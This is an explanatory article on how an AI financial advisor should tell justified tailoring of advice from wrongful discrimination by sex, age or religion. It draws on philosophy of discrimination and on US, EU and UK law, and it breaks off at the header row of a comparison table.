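# How an AI financial advisor should decide which differences between clients may change its advice

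## What a financial advisor must know about a client

Financial advice covers how much to save, what to invest in, which products to buy and how quickly to spend in retirement. A good advisor gives different people different answers, because a portfolio that suits a 30-year-old with a steady job can ruin a retiree who lives off her savings. But some differences in treatment are wrongful discrimination, such as steering a woman into safer, lower-earning investments than a man in the same position only because she is a woman. Human advisors have long had to tell these cases apart. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now have to as well, because a great many people bring them questions about money.

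### What advice decides

Most personal financial advice concerns four decisions. A client must decide how much of this year's income to save, what percentage of her portfolio to hold in stocks or stock funds (her equity share), which products to buy, and how fast to draw down her savings in retirement. Stocks have earned more than bonds or cash over most long periods, but they can lose half their value in a bad crash. The choice of product matters even within one category, since a cheap fund that owns thousands of companies carries much less risk than a handful of single stocks. In retirement, she could be broke at 88 if she draws down her savings too fast, or scrimp for decades unnecessarily if she does it too slowly.

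Economists usually approach these decisions through life cycle theory, in which a household tries to keep its standard of living fairly steady over its lifetime despite uncertain wages, investment returns and lifespan. According to *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), the theory's broad recommendations include a solid savings buffer, money in diversified stock funds, and an equity share that declines with age. Nearly everyone can follow this general advice, but the right savings amounts and equity shares depend on the client.

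Suppose two people have $50,000 each. One is 30 and will not touch the money until she retires, and the other needs it for a house deposit next spring. No single percentage in stocks suits them both. If both hold stock funds and the market falls by 30%, each has $35,000 left. The 30-year-old can wait decades for a recovery, but the other probably can no longer buy the house. Keeping both in cash would protect the deposit, but the 30-year-old would give up most of her growth.

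Human advisors charge for this kind of tailoring and often fail to deliver it. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a 2017 study of Canadian households by Foerster and colleagues, who found that advisors' own characteristics, such as how they liked to invest, explained more of the variation between client portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. Very different clients ended up with similar portfolios. They also paid about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for comparable lifecycle funds, which adjust their mix automatically as the investor ages.

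### The terms

A recommendation should fit the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk, a requirement that professionals call suitability. A fund that locks money up for ten years is unsuitable for the house buyer, however good the fund is. The law imposes some version of this duty on many advisors.

Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty about returns a client is willing to accept. A client who sold everything in the last crash, and expects to do the same in the next one, has low risk tolerance. Risk capacity is how large a loss a client could absorb without giving up essential goals. A retiree who pays her rent out of her portfolio has little capacity even if she is comfortable with risk, so an advisor has to find out about both. Time horizon is how long until the client needs the money. Parents saving for a newborn's university costs have about eighteen years.

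All of these facts are relevant, meaning they change which option best serves the client's own goals. If a client has wealthy friends whom the firm would like to meet, that may change which option best serves the firm, but it is no reason to put her in a different fund.

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. An advisor cannot simply ignore such traits. A Muslim client who avoids interest, for example, will want her advisor to know that she does.

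Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when an advisor shows growth funds to men and bond funds to women. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others. For example, a firm that accepts only clients with at least $250,000 to invest has a disparate impact if far fewer Black than white households have that much, even if the firm never considers race. Outside the United States, lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination.

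Statistical discrimination is treating a person according to the average of a group to which they belong. For example, an advisor might offer a woman fewer stocks because women on average report less appetite for risk, without asking about hers. Even if the average is accurate, she may be nothing like it. Yet advice can hardly do without averages. A target-date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches, gives the same mix to everyone who plans to retire in 2055, and few people object. An advisor therefore has to decide which averages it may rely on, for which groups, and when to ask the client instead.

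### From a questionnaire to a conversation

Software has given investment advice for years, mostly through robo-advisors such as Wealthfront and Betterment. Feng and colleagues describe the usual process, which starts with the client filling in a questionnaire about goals, investment horizon and risk tolerance. The software builds a portfolio from the answers, typically with Modern Portfolio Theory, a mathematical method for finding the highest expected return at a given level of risk. It then monitors the markets and rebalances the portfolio, selling investments that have grown beyond their planned share and buying those that have fallen below it. It may also sell losing investments to reduce the client's tax bill.

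In a purely rule-based system of this kind, the software's only information about the client comes from the questionnaire. Two people who tick the same boxes get the same portfolio, and if the form has no box for sex, then sex cannot directly affect the result. The rules can still have a disparate impact, since the boxes people tick differ between groups. The drawback of this design is that the questionnaire is coarse. It may distinguish a cautious client from a bold one, but it has no place to record that a client supports a disabled brother. Robo-advisors also deal mostly with investments and leave out much of retirement and estate planning. Feng and colleagues note that purely rule-based systems are getting rarer because newer platforms mix in machine learning and chatbots.

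A language model bases its advice on whatever text it receives. To find out what people write, Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to compose three prompts in their own words, including whichever details they thought would help: a description of their finances, a request for advice on spending and saving, and a request for advice on investing. In a real chat, such text can include a first name, a dialect, spelling mistakes, or a passing mention of a husband or a church. Any of these details can change the advice, even though they aren't fields on a form and no programmer wrote a rule for handling them. Choukhmane and colleagues also point out that general-purpose models, unlike robo-advisors, were not optimised by their developers to improve household finances.

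During 2026 the models also gained access to users' financial accounts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a user who connects her accounts lets ChatGPT read her balances, transactions, investments and debts. ChatGPT can also store "Financial memories", for example that she still owes her parents money, and use them in later conversations. Claude gained a similar feature in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), Claude receives each linked account's bank, type, balance, any credit limit, and up to two years of payments. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Google's Gemini can also analyse spending, through Google Wallet.

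OpenAI shows how account data changes ChatGPT's advice by comparing two answers to the same request, for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without the data, ChatGPT suggests cancelling a few subscriptions and cutting takeout from five times a week to two, which would suit almost anyone. With the data, it uses the user's $110,000 salary and about three months of spending. It finds about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks and proposes a cap of $450 a month. It does the same for shopping, transport and groceries, and estimates possible savings of about $705 a month.

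The second answer is more useful, but two years of payment records can also reveal a weekly donation to a mosque, a prescription, a payment to a fertility clinic, or money sent to family abroad. A client may therefore disclose a protected trait without ever stating it, and these neutral facts can become proxies that affect a decision as the trait itself would.

Anthropic says its feature is read-only and not designed to give investment advice, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not replace a professional. But Anthropic also suggests that new users ask whether they can afford a trip this spring or how much they could save each month. An answer to either question is advice in the ordinary sense, whatever its legal status.

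### How many people ask

OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. Estimates of the share of adults who use AI for financial guidance vary widely. Choukhmane and colleagues cite 2025 surveys by J.D. Power and Lloyds Banking Group in which around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom reported doing so. In a Gallup study with the brokerage Edward Jones, described in Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and 18% of those had used AI, or about 13 or 14% of all adults. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of consumers using AI for money management at 15% and Claude's at 4%. The gap between 14% and 50% is too wide to be sampling error, and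 is presumably due mostly to differences in what the surveys counted as guidance.

Little of this seems to happen through banks and brokers. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) polled a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults in autumn 2025. Only 7% said they had knowingly encountered AI investment advice from a financial company.

People who use AI for financial guidance also differ from the general public. About one in four Gen Z adults and millennials in the United States have used it, Kemp reports, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Gallup also sorted people by how well their finances support the life they want. Among those who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of the financially fulfilled. Only 14% of the stressed had worked with a professional advisor, compared with 60% of the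 fulfilled. A poor answer from a language model will therefore often reach someone who has no professional to check it with.

People use these tools without trusting them much. Gallup found that only 3% of Americans have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. In the Consumer Reports survey, 75% were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment. The survey also asked which kinds of personal data, such as employment history and location, respondents would let AI use to help make financial decisions about them. Forty percent chose none of the kinds listed. That question was about decisions companies make about people, such as loan decisions, and respondents might share more with a tool that works for them.

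### Two clients, two errors

Daniel and Laura are both 40. Each earns $80,000 a year in a secure job, has no debt, and keeps six months of expenses in cash. Each has $60,000 in a retirement account, adds $8,000 to it every year, and plans to retire at 67. Each could see the account lose a third of its value without selling. The only difference between them is that Daniel is a man and Laura is a woman. Both ask an AI advisor how much of the account should be in stocks.

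Suppose the advisor recommends 80% in stocks to Daniel and 70% to Laura, with the rest in bonds. If stocks return 5% a year after inflation and bonds return 2%, his mix earns 4.4% and hers 4.1%. After 27 years he has about $592,000 in today's money and she has about $560,000. Her account would have fluctuated less along the way, and a more cautious client might gladly give up $32,000 for that. But Laura is exactly as cautious as Daniel, so unless being a woman itself bears on the question, she has too little in stocks, he has too much, or both. Real models also give men and women different advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues added a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts, the models recommended a higher equity share for men than for women.

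Suppose the only change is that Laura has a progressive illness and expects to stop working in three years. If the advisor still gives her the same 80% as Daniel because everyone deserves equal treatment, it has failed her badly, since she will need the money much sooner and can afford to lose far less of it. Many legal systems treat a disabling illness as a protected trait, so an advisor told to disregard every protected trait would ignore this difference and make the same mistake.

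Current models show signs of that error too. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated whole lifetimes of following the advice of GPT-5.2, the latest model behind ChatGPT when they ran their analysis, and got similar results with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The advice was sound on the broad points, but it relied on round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules instead of adjusting to the person's changing circumstances. It also had people cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough accessible savings to carry them through. A more structured prompt that set out the client's finances in detail and mentioned life cycle planning reduced the reliance on such rules.

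More information about a client helps an advisor notice differences that should change its advice, but it also lets the advisor act on differences that shouldn't. If the advisor receives only Laura's balances and retirement date, it can't treat her worse for being a woman, but it also can't find out that she is ill. If it also has her messages, its stored memories of her and two years of her card payments, it can plan around the illness, but it can also tell that she is a woman and set her equity share based on that.

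## What makes a distinction between clients justified

Most people would agree that Laura's illness should change her advice and that her sex should not, but explaining why is harder. Philosophers have mostly taken up the subject in the past two decades, and they still disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. An advisor can't ignore this disagreement, because theories that agree in easy cases give different answers in harder ones.

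Ruth is 62 and plans to retire at 65. Her advisor recommends 50% in stocks, but would recommend 80% to a 35-year-old with the same salary, savings and attitude to risk. Laura's advisor recommends 70% in stocks to her and 80% to Daniel, because women on average report less appetite for risk than men. Sam Khan asks for a simple retirement fund and doesn't mention religion. Because of his surname, his advisor offers him sharia-compliant funds, which avoid interest and industries such as alcohol and gambling.

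All three advisors may be discriminating in the broadest sense of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines as disadvantaging someone because of some trait she has. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that a law setting the driving age at 16 discriminates by age in this sense and is clearly permissible. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, narrows the term to treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups, which are groups, such as sexes, races and religions, that affect how people deal with one another in many parts of life. Star signs don't define such groups, but age, sex and religion do, so the three cases all need a further test.

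### What the wrong consists in

The oldest idea is to treat like cases alike. On this view, a decision-maker wrongs someone by disadvantaging her because of a trait irrelevant to the decision. Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) gives the example of a university that rejects a Black student because of his race, which has nothing to do with the proper criteria for admission. Rejecting a white student because of his race would be wrong for the same reason. Gardner's *Discrimination* (2018) also emphasises the discriminator's reasons, and argues that discrimination is sometimes objectionable because it disadvantages a person for no good reason. Advisors can apply this idea easily, since they already have to ask which facts are relevant to a client's goals.

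But relevance depends on whose goal counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner whose racist customers will leave if he hires staff of a certain race. Race is relevant to his profits, but he still discriminates if he rejects an applicant because of it. Nor does using an irrelevant factor always amount to discrimination. An employer who tosses a coin to choose between two applicants decides arbitrarily, but doesn't discriminate against the loser. Moreau adds that the relevance view isn't necessarily connected with inequality, although most anti-discrimination laws are framed as ways of treating people as equals.

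In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman (2008) argues that drawing a distinction is wrong when it demeans any of the people affected. A law that sends Black passengers to the back of the bus demeans them, but a minimum driving age doesn't demean 15-year-olds. What an act expresses depends on history and convention, so neither the actor's intentions nor the victim's feelings determine whether it demeans someone. Hellman also holds that people can demean only those they have power over. Moreau doubts this, because a male student can demean a female classmate of equal standing by keeping her out of a study group. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson raises a more basic objection. A tourist who utters a local slur has broken a convention, but if he couldn't have known and nobody suffers, it is unclear that he has done wrong. Conventions may matter only because of the harm or bad attitudes that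 usually go with breaking them.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for someone's standing as a person, even without contempt. Respecting a person as an equal requires making some effort to find out what her interests are and giving them the same weight as anyone else's. An employer who takes a worker's sex as a reason to discount her interests fails to do this, whatever he believes about women. Eidelson also thinks that respect includes treating people as individuals, and his *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of that phrase. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, as a football manager does when he sets a training plan for each player. In the thick sense, it means recognising that a person shapes her own life, and so taking due account of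 what her own important choices reveal about her. Respect of this kind can require an advisor to consider more facts, but never to exclude true and relevant ones, even facts about race.

Some philosophers reply that a bad attitude makes a person blameworthy without making the act wrong. For example, a man who saves a drowning stranger in hope of a reward still acts permissibly. Language models add to the difficulty because they may have no attitudes at all. Applying Eidelson's theory to a model probably requires asking whether its developers took reasonable care to find out how it treats different users.

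If attitudes don't determine whether a distinction is justified, the obvious alternative is harm. *Private Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2006) defends a consequentialist account on which harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off and don't deserve to be. Much of this harm accumulates from small acts by many people, which together keep a group behind. In the standard counterexample, a boss fires a woman out of secret sexism, but she soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his motive, and other women are no worse off. Most people still think he wronged her. Critics also object that one person's contribution to a group's disadvantage is usually too small to matter. That objection is much weaker for a language model, because a popular model that nudges women towards bonds could affect millions of clients, while a stockbroker with the same habit affects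 a few hundred.

Moreau concludes that discrimination can be wrong in several ways, each of which she regards as a failure to treat someone as an equal. It can subordinate a social group by giving its members less power and consideration than others. It can deny someone a basic good, meaning something they need to be, and be seen as, a full participant in their society. It can also violate what Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, calls deliberative freedom, which is the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to treat a trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a disadvantage, and without constantly having that trait in mind. Any one of the three is enough to make discrimination wrongful.

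Hellman replied in *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals* that the loss of basic goods and the loss of deliberative freedom both seem to reduce to subordination. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, also denies that deliberative freedom is a separate ground for objecting to discrimination. But Lippert-Rasmussen, long the best-known defender of the harm account, now calls the prospects "bleak" for any theory that explains every case by a single factor. He thinks that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some central cases, but that all three explain discrimination by algorithms less well.

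### Ruth, Laura and Sam

The theories largely agree that Ruth's lower equity share is justified. On the relevance view, she and the 35-year-old are not alike, because she will need her money soon and has only three more years of wages to make up a loss. The lower share also protects her from harm, expresses no contempt for older people, and doesn't reflect anyone's low opinion of her.

That agreement depends on her age reflecting her actual finances. Suppose Ruth has a pension that covers all her expenses and is investing for her grandchildren, who won't touch the money for 25 years. If the advisor still recommends 50% because she is 62, it is relying on a difference that no longer bears on her goals. If she has explained all this and the advisor ignores her, it also fails to meet Eidelson's requirement to take account of her own choices. And if it moves her out of stocks because it assumes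 people her age can't follow the market, Hellman would have good reason to call the recommendation demeaning, even if 50% were the right allocation.

Laura has told her advisor how much risk she will accept, and her answer is the same as Daniel's. Given that answer, her sex adds almost no information, so recommending a lower share for her treats like cases differently. It also disregards what she has said about herself and would probably leave her with less to retire on. The advisor might say that it was protecting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as paternalistic discrimination, using the example of a ban on women doing dangerous work. Even if such a ban makes a woman safer overall, it takes away some of her authority over her own decisions.

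The theories disagree if Laura has said nothing about risk. On a simple relevance view, the advisor may use her sex as weak evidence of her preferences. Eidelson's position is less straightforward, since he allows humble inferences from group membership but also expects some effort to learn what a person's interests are. Hellman would ask what it means for an advisor to assume that a woman is timid with money, given how long men kept women out of financial decisions. Moreau would object that Laura bears the consequences of an assumption other people make about women. On the harm account, much depends on how many women receive the same treatment and whether they already retire with less money.

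Sam's case divides the theories most. If he is an observant Muslim, his religion strongly affects which fund suits him, and an offer of sharia-compliant funds could save him from a product he would later regret. If the advisor merely adds these funds to its usual list, it does him little or no harm even if he is an atheist. A consequentialist might therefore welcome the practice, provided enough people named Khan find it useful. Replacing the usual list would do more harm, because sharia-compliant funds leave out ordinary bonds and most bank shares, and Sam might never learn what he had missed.

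Moreau gives the strongest reason for objecting even to the friendly version. She discusses Craig and Mullins, a couple whom a Colorado baker refused to make a wedding cake because of his religious beliefs about marriage. When the story became public, another shop gave them a beautiful rainbow cake for free, but in their eyes this did not undo the wrong. Moreau suggests that the refusal had made their sexual orientation an issue in their wedding planning, when they had wanted, in part, not to have to think about it. Offering Sam a sharia-compliant fund he didn't ask for is far milder than a refusal, but it does make his supposed religion an issue in a conversation about his pension. Eidelson's theory suggests a different complaint. A person's religion is usually one of the choices that define him, and the advisor has guessed Sam's from a name he was born with.

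None of this counts against offering sharia-compliant funds to clients who ask for them, even if the funds charge more. Moreau says a believer has no complaint of discrimination if her pilgrimage is expensive because few others want to make the journey, since the cost follows from her own commitments and not from other people's assumptions about her. Sam's advisor could avoid most of the trouble by asking every client whether they prefer not to invest in anything, for religious or other reasons. Muslims would then hear about the option, and so would Quakers who avoid arms manufacturers, without the advisor having to guess anyone's religion.

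### When the average is true

In Laura's case, the advisor's defence that the average is true is not sufficient. Hellman notes that race and sex help to predict many outcomes that banks and employers care about, and that moral and legal norms restrict their use even when it is rational. If using a generalisation were wrong only when it was false, an employer with correct figures on parental leave could justifiably refuse to hire women of a certain age.

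A difference between group averages can also be real but of little use in advising an individual client. Suppose a test scores risk tolerance from 0 to 100. Men average 55 and women 50, and scores within each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A woman picked at random will then be more risk-tolerant than a man picked at random about 43% of the time, so an advisor that assumes the man is more risk-tolerant will do only slightly better than chance.

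Still, advice needs averages of some kind, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued, among other things, that even evidence about an individual relies on generalisations. Liu and Liang (2020), who go on to defend respect for individuality, illustrate this with someone who calls another person "sweetie". This seemingly individual evidence suggests that the two are a couple only because usually only couples talk that way. Similarly, if Laura says that she held on to her stocks through the last crash, her advisor learns something about how she might act in the next one only because people who held on once tend to do so again.

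Schauer also emphasised that assessing everyone individually takes effort. Eidelson draws on Schauer's discussion of laws about dangerous dogs. A city could test the temperament of every dog, or it could ban certain breeds. Testing is more accurate, but it may not be worth the trouble if many dogs of those breeds are dangerous, most others are not, and mistakes in either direction do little damage. The case for relying on a group average therefore depends on how accurate the average is, how much harm the errors do, and how much effort it would take to find out more.

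An advisor can often find out more with very little effort. A city needs a trained examiner to test a dog, but an advisor that already talks to its clients can ask them. Suppose Laura answers a few questions about risk, and the errors in such answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The statistically best estimate then gives her answers a weight of 80% and the average for her sex a weight of 20%. If Daniel gives identical answers, the estimates for them differ by 1 point, rather than the 5 points they would have differed by if the advisor hadn't asked.

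An advisor that cared only about accuracy would still use that last point. Eidelson's account of individuality gives no reason to forbid this, because he holds that respect never requires ignoring true and relevant information. He had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that treating people as individuals doesn't mean giving up generalisation. Hellman's and Moreau's theories do give reasons to forbid it, and those reasons seem strong enough here. The advisor would gain almost no accuracy by keeping sex in the calculation, and its women clients would all know, or could find out, that it rates them lower for being women.

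Sometimes a client refuses to say how she would feel in a market crash, or doesn't know. The advisor still has to recommend something, but it can start from an average for everyone in her financial position, women and men together. This average is also a generalisation and will be wrong for many people, but its mistakes aren't based on sex.

Another reply to Schauer is that a rule's errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. Anyone who lives long enough will be both 35 and 62. If advisors recommend fewer stocks to older clients, each client gets the larger share in youth and the smaller one later, so the rule treats people much alike over a lifetime. A rule based on sex doesn't even out. It gives Laura a lower share of stocks at 25, at 40 and at 55, and she may face the same assumption from her mortgage broker and pension provider. Moreau describes a similar pattern with race, in which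 an employer assumes a Black applicant is late for an interview because he is lazy, but blames the traffic when a white applicant is late. Each assumption may do the Black applicant only a little harm, but he bears the burden of such assumptions wherever he goes.

The lifetime argument does not excuse everything an advisor might do to older clients. If a firm stops answering questions from anyone over 70, it does not help a 71-year-old that she could have asked at 40, because she did not have the question then. Distinctions based on age are easier to justify mainly because an advisor has to know when a client will need her money and can often infer this from her age.

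### Advice compared with lending and hiring

Philosophers and lawyers have worked out most of these ideas with employers, landlords, universities and banks in mind. These institutions decide who gets something scarce, largely for their own purposes. A bank uses a prediction about an applicant to protect itself from default, and an employer who gives one candidate the job has to turn the others away. An advisor's recommendation isn't scarce in that way, because recommending 80% to Daniel doesn't stop the advisor from recommending 80% to Laura.

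The difference also affects who bears the loss from a mistake. If a bank treats a reliable borrower as a risky one, the borrower suffers, but the bank can at least argue that cruder methods would cost it money. An advisor has no comparable argument, because it is supposed to serve the client's ends and has no legitimate loss of its own to weigh against hers. So it should first ask whether a distinction helps the person it applies to. Ruth's lower equity share helps her, but Laura's does not, given what she has said about risk.

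Comparison between clients matters less here than it does in hiring. *Two Concepts of Discrimination*, a 2016 article by Hellman, contrasts two views of what makes discrimination wrong. On the comparative view, it fails to treat people as equals. On the non-comparative view, it fails to treat each person as she is entitled to be treated, regardless of how others are treated. Laura's first complaint is non-comparative, because cutting Daniel to 70% would remove the inequality but leave both of them with the wrong portfolio. The comparison with Daniel is still useful as evidence of what the advisor would have told Laura had she been a man. She may also have a comparative complaint, since she can reasonably resent being assumed to be more timid than Daniel, even if the money involved is trivial.

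Helping the client is a good starting point, but it doesn't settle every case. A practice can help most members of a group and not the rest. If 70 in 100 clients named Khan are glad to hear about sharia-compliant funds and 30 feel singled out, the practice helps on average, but Sam may be one of the 30. There may also be more than one client. If a married couple asks for joint advice, a plan that maximises their combined wealth by having the wife stop paying into her own pension could leave her badly off after a divorce. Her interests and her husband's then compete much as two job applicants' do, and the advisor has to be fair to both.

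Some of what an advisory firm provides is scarce. The firm is allocating a limited resource when it sends some clients to an experienced human planner and leaves others with a chatbot, when it decides who may borrow money to invest, and when it chooses who gets a place in a fund with limited room. These decisions raise the same questions as decisions about hiring and lending, and a client who is refused can't be reassured by the idea that the system exists to serve her.

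The distinction between advice and allocation is least reliable when the firm profits from treating clients differently. Suppose Ruth has $200,000 to invest, and the firm can recommend either a low-cost mix of funds that earns it $200 a year or an annuity, a contract that pays her an income for life, that earns it a 6% commission, or $12,000. The firm can have honest reasons to suggest annuities to people of 62 and not to people of 35, because someone close to retirement may want an income she can't outlive. It can therefore defend its recommendation by pointing to Ruth's age, just as the restaurant owner could point to his customers' preferences. To find out whether her age or the commission explains the recommendation, the firm could run the same case again with both products paying it the same amount. If the advisor then recommends the funds, the commission was the reason it recommended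 the annuity.

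## What the law requires and forbids

US securities regulators expect a brokerage firm to consider a client's age and marital status when it recommends a portfolio. If the client asks the same firm for a loan, federal law forbids it to refuse because of either. Regulators wrote the first rule to stop firms from selling people unsuitable investments. Congress wrote the second to stop lenders from turning away creditworthy women, and later extended it to protect other groups. A company whose AI advisor discusses both investing and borrowing has to follow both rules, sometimes in the same conversation.

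### The duty to tailor advice

In the United States, brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019. The SEC (2022) requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given her investment profile, even if the product could suit other customers.

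The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, says a customer's profile includes their age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, and risk tolerance. Investment advisers, who usually charge for ongoing advice rather than for each trade, owe their clients a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations gives brokers and advisers the same list of factors, which adds debts and marital status to those in the eCFR.

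Neither list mentions sex, race or religion, but both include any other information the customer discloses in connection with the advice. If a client says her faith forbids her to earn interest, that becomes part of her profile.

In the European Union, the suitability test comes from MiFID II, a 2014 directive. Before advising a client, a firm must find out about her knowledge and experience, her financial situation, including her ability to bear losses, and her objectives, including her risk tolerance. Under a 2017 regulation, her financial situation includes her regular income, assets and regular commitments. Her objectives include how long she wants to hold the investment, its purpose and, since 2022, any sustainability preferences. To judge her knowledge and experience, the firm looks at her past trading, education and profession.

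Neither European text names age, but the European Securities and Markets Authority lists it in its guidelines, along with marital status, family situation and employment. The authority explains that age matters mostly because it affects how much risk a client will take and how long she is willing to hold an investment. A firm that can't obtain the information it needs must not recommend anything. The firm remains responsible for the assessment even if software does all of it. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same test after leaving the EU, but since April 2026 firms there may also offer "targeted support", in which they suggest products to groups of consumers with similar needs.

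These duties implicitly rule out some discrimination. If Laura has said that she is as comfortable with risk as Daniel, a broker who recommends 70% in stocks to her because she is a woman is not basing the recommendation on her profile. But a regulator who read only Laura's file would probably find nothing wrong, because she is 40, has 27 years until retirement, and holds a portfolio that many professionals would recommend to someone like her. Someone would have to compare her file with Daniel's to see the problem, and suitability rules don't require that.

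Courts have not settled whether the duties apply to general-purpose chatbots. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are paid to advise others about securities, but exempts publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied the exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. A chatbot that reads a user's accounts and recommends 80% in stocks is much less like a newsletter. Still, its developer might argue that it sells a general tool and isn't in the business of giving investment advice.

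### What US discrimination law covers

The best-known US law against financial discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). It forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. The law applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", as quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). (Regulation B is the set of detailed rules under the act.) Advice about which funds to buy is not a credit transaction, so ECOA doesn't cover it.

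An AI advisor can come under ECOA when it discusses borrowing. For some purposes, Regulation B counts a business as a creditor if it regularly refers people to lenders, and the regulation forbids creditors to discourage applicants because of a protected trait. One of its examples is telling an applicant not to bother applying after he says he is retired, which a chatbot could easily do in an answer meant to be helpful.

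Even in lending, Congress treated some protected traits differently from others. A lender's statistical scoring system may use age to predict repayment, as long as it doesn't count age against applicants who are 62 or over, such as Ruth. It may not use any other protected trait. A lender may ask about marital status to find out what rights it would have if the applicant failed to repay the loan, but not to decide whether the applicant is creditworthy.

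The most important federal statute for investment advice is Section 1981, which dates from 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It also covers the benefits and terms of a contract, so a firm that gave Black clients worse advice under the same advisory agreement could be liable. The Supreme Court reads "race" to include ancestry and ethnicity. But Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, religion or age, and it prohibits only intentional discrimination. Since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a claimant must also show that she would have been treated differently if not for her race.

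A standard that requires intent is hard to apply to a language model. If a model gives different advice when a user mentions that she is Black, her race plainly caused the difference, but it may be impossible to find a person who intended it. A court might infer intent if the company knew about the pattern and did nothing. It would be much less likely to do so if the company had never looked, which gives companies an incentive not to look.

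Disabled clients have somewhat better protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to the offices of banks, accountants, insurers and other service businesses. It requires them to make reasonable changes to their usual practices for disabled customers, which sometimes means treating those customers differently. But courts disagree about whether it covers a business that exists only online.

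State laws vary widely. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people to full and equal services "in all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", regardless of sex, race, religion, disability, marital status and some other traits. In 1985 the California Supreme Court applied it to car washes and a nightclub that gave women discounts, so it could probably apply to a firm that gave women more cautious portfolios. Outside disability cases, though, the claimant generally has to prove intentional discrimination. Texas and Georgia have no general law against discrimination by businesses that serve the public, except on the basis of disability.

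No federal statute directly forbids an advisor to recommend fewer stocks to a woman because she is a woman. In 2022 the CFPB tried to close part of this gap by telling its examiners to treat discrimination in any consumer financial product as an unfair practice, whether or not credit was involved. A federal court in Texas struck the policy down in 2023, ruling that Congress had not clearly given the bureau such broad power. The policy would have done little for clients of investment firms anyway, because the SEC, not the CFPB, regulates most of those firms.

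### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law covers services in general, so it doesn't have the same gap. A 2000 directive forbids discrimination by race or ethnic origin in goods and services available to the public, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. Both cover investment advice, and both forbid direct and indirect discrimination. A firm can defend a neutral practice that burdens one group by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally can't be defended this way, although the 2004 directive allows some single-sex services when there is a good enough reason. That directive also let insurers charge men and women different prices, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011).

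Neither EU directive covers religion, age, disability or sexual orientation. The European Commission proposed a directive on these traits in 2008, but member states have never agreed to it. Some national laws go further, as Germany's does for certain kinds of contract.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers more traits in a single statute. It applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", so being free doesn't exempt a chatbot. The act protects clients from discrimination based on race, sex, religion or belief, disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and age. It protects marital status at work but not in services, so an advisor may ask whether a client is married and plan accordingly.

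The act also contains exceptions for financial services, the broadest of which concerns age. A provider of banking, credit, insurance, pension, investment or payment services may treat people differently by age, but if it uses age to assess risk, it must rely on relevant information from a source it can reasonably trust. This exception easily covers Ruth's lower equity share. It may also cover a firm that refuses all new clients over 70, which would be much harder to defend under Moreau's or Hellman's theory.

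The law treats disability differently. Insurers may consider it if they have relevant and reliable information, but service providers in general must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Treating a disabled person more favourably is not discrimination against anyone else, so Daniel could not claim discrimination if an advisor spent an extra hour on Laura's plan because of her illness.

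The table shows how these laws apply to three recommendations. Sam's entry is based on the assumption that the firm replaced the funds on its usual list with sharia-compliant ones.

| Law | Laura gets fewer stocks because she is a woman | Ruth gets fewer stocks because she is 62 | Sam sees only sharia-compliant funds because of his surname |
|---|---|---|---|
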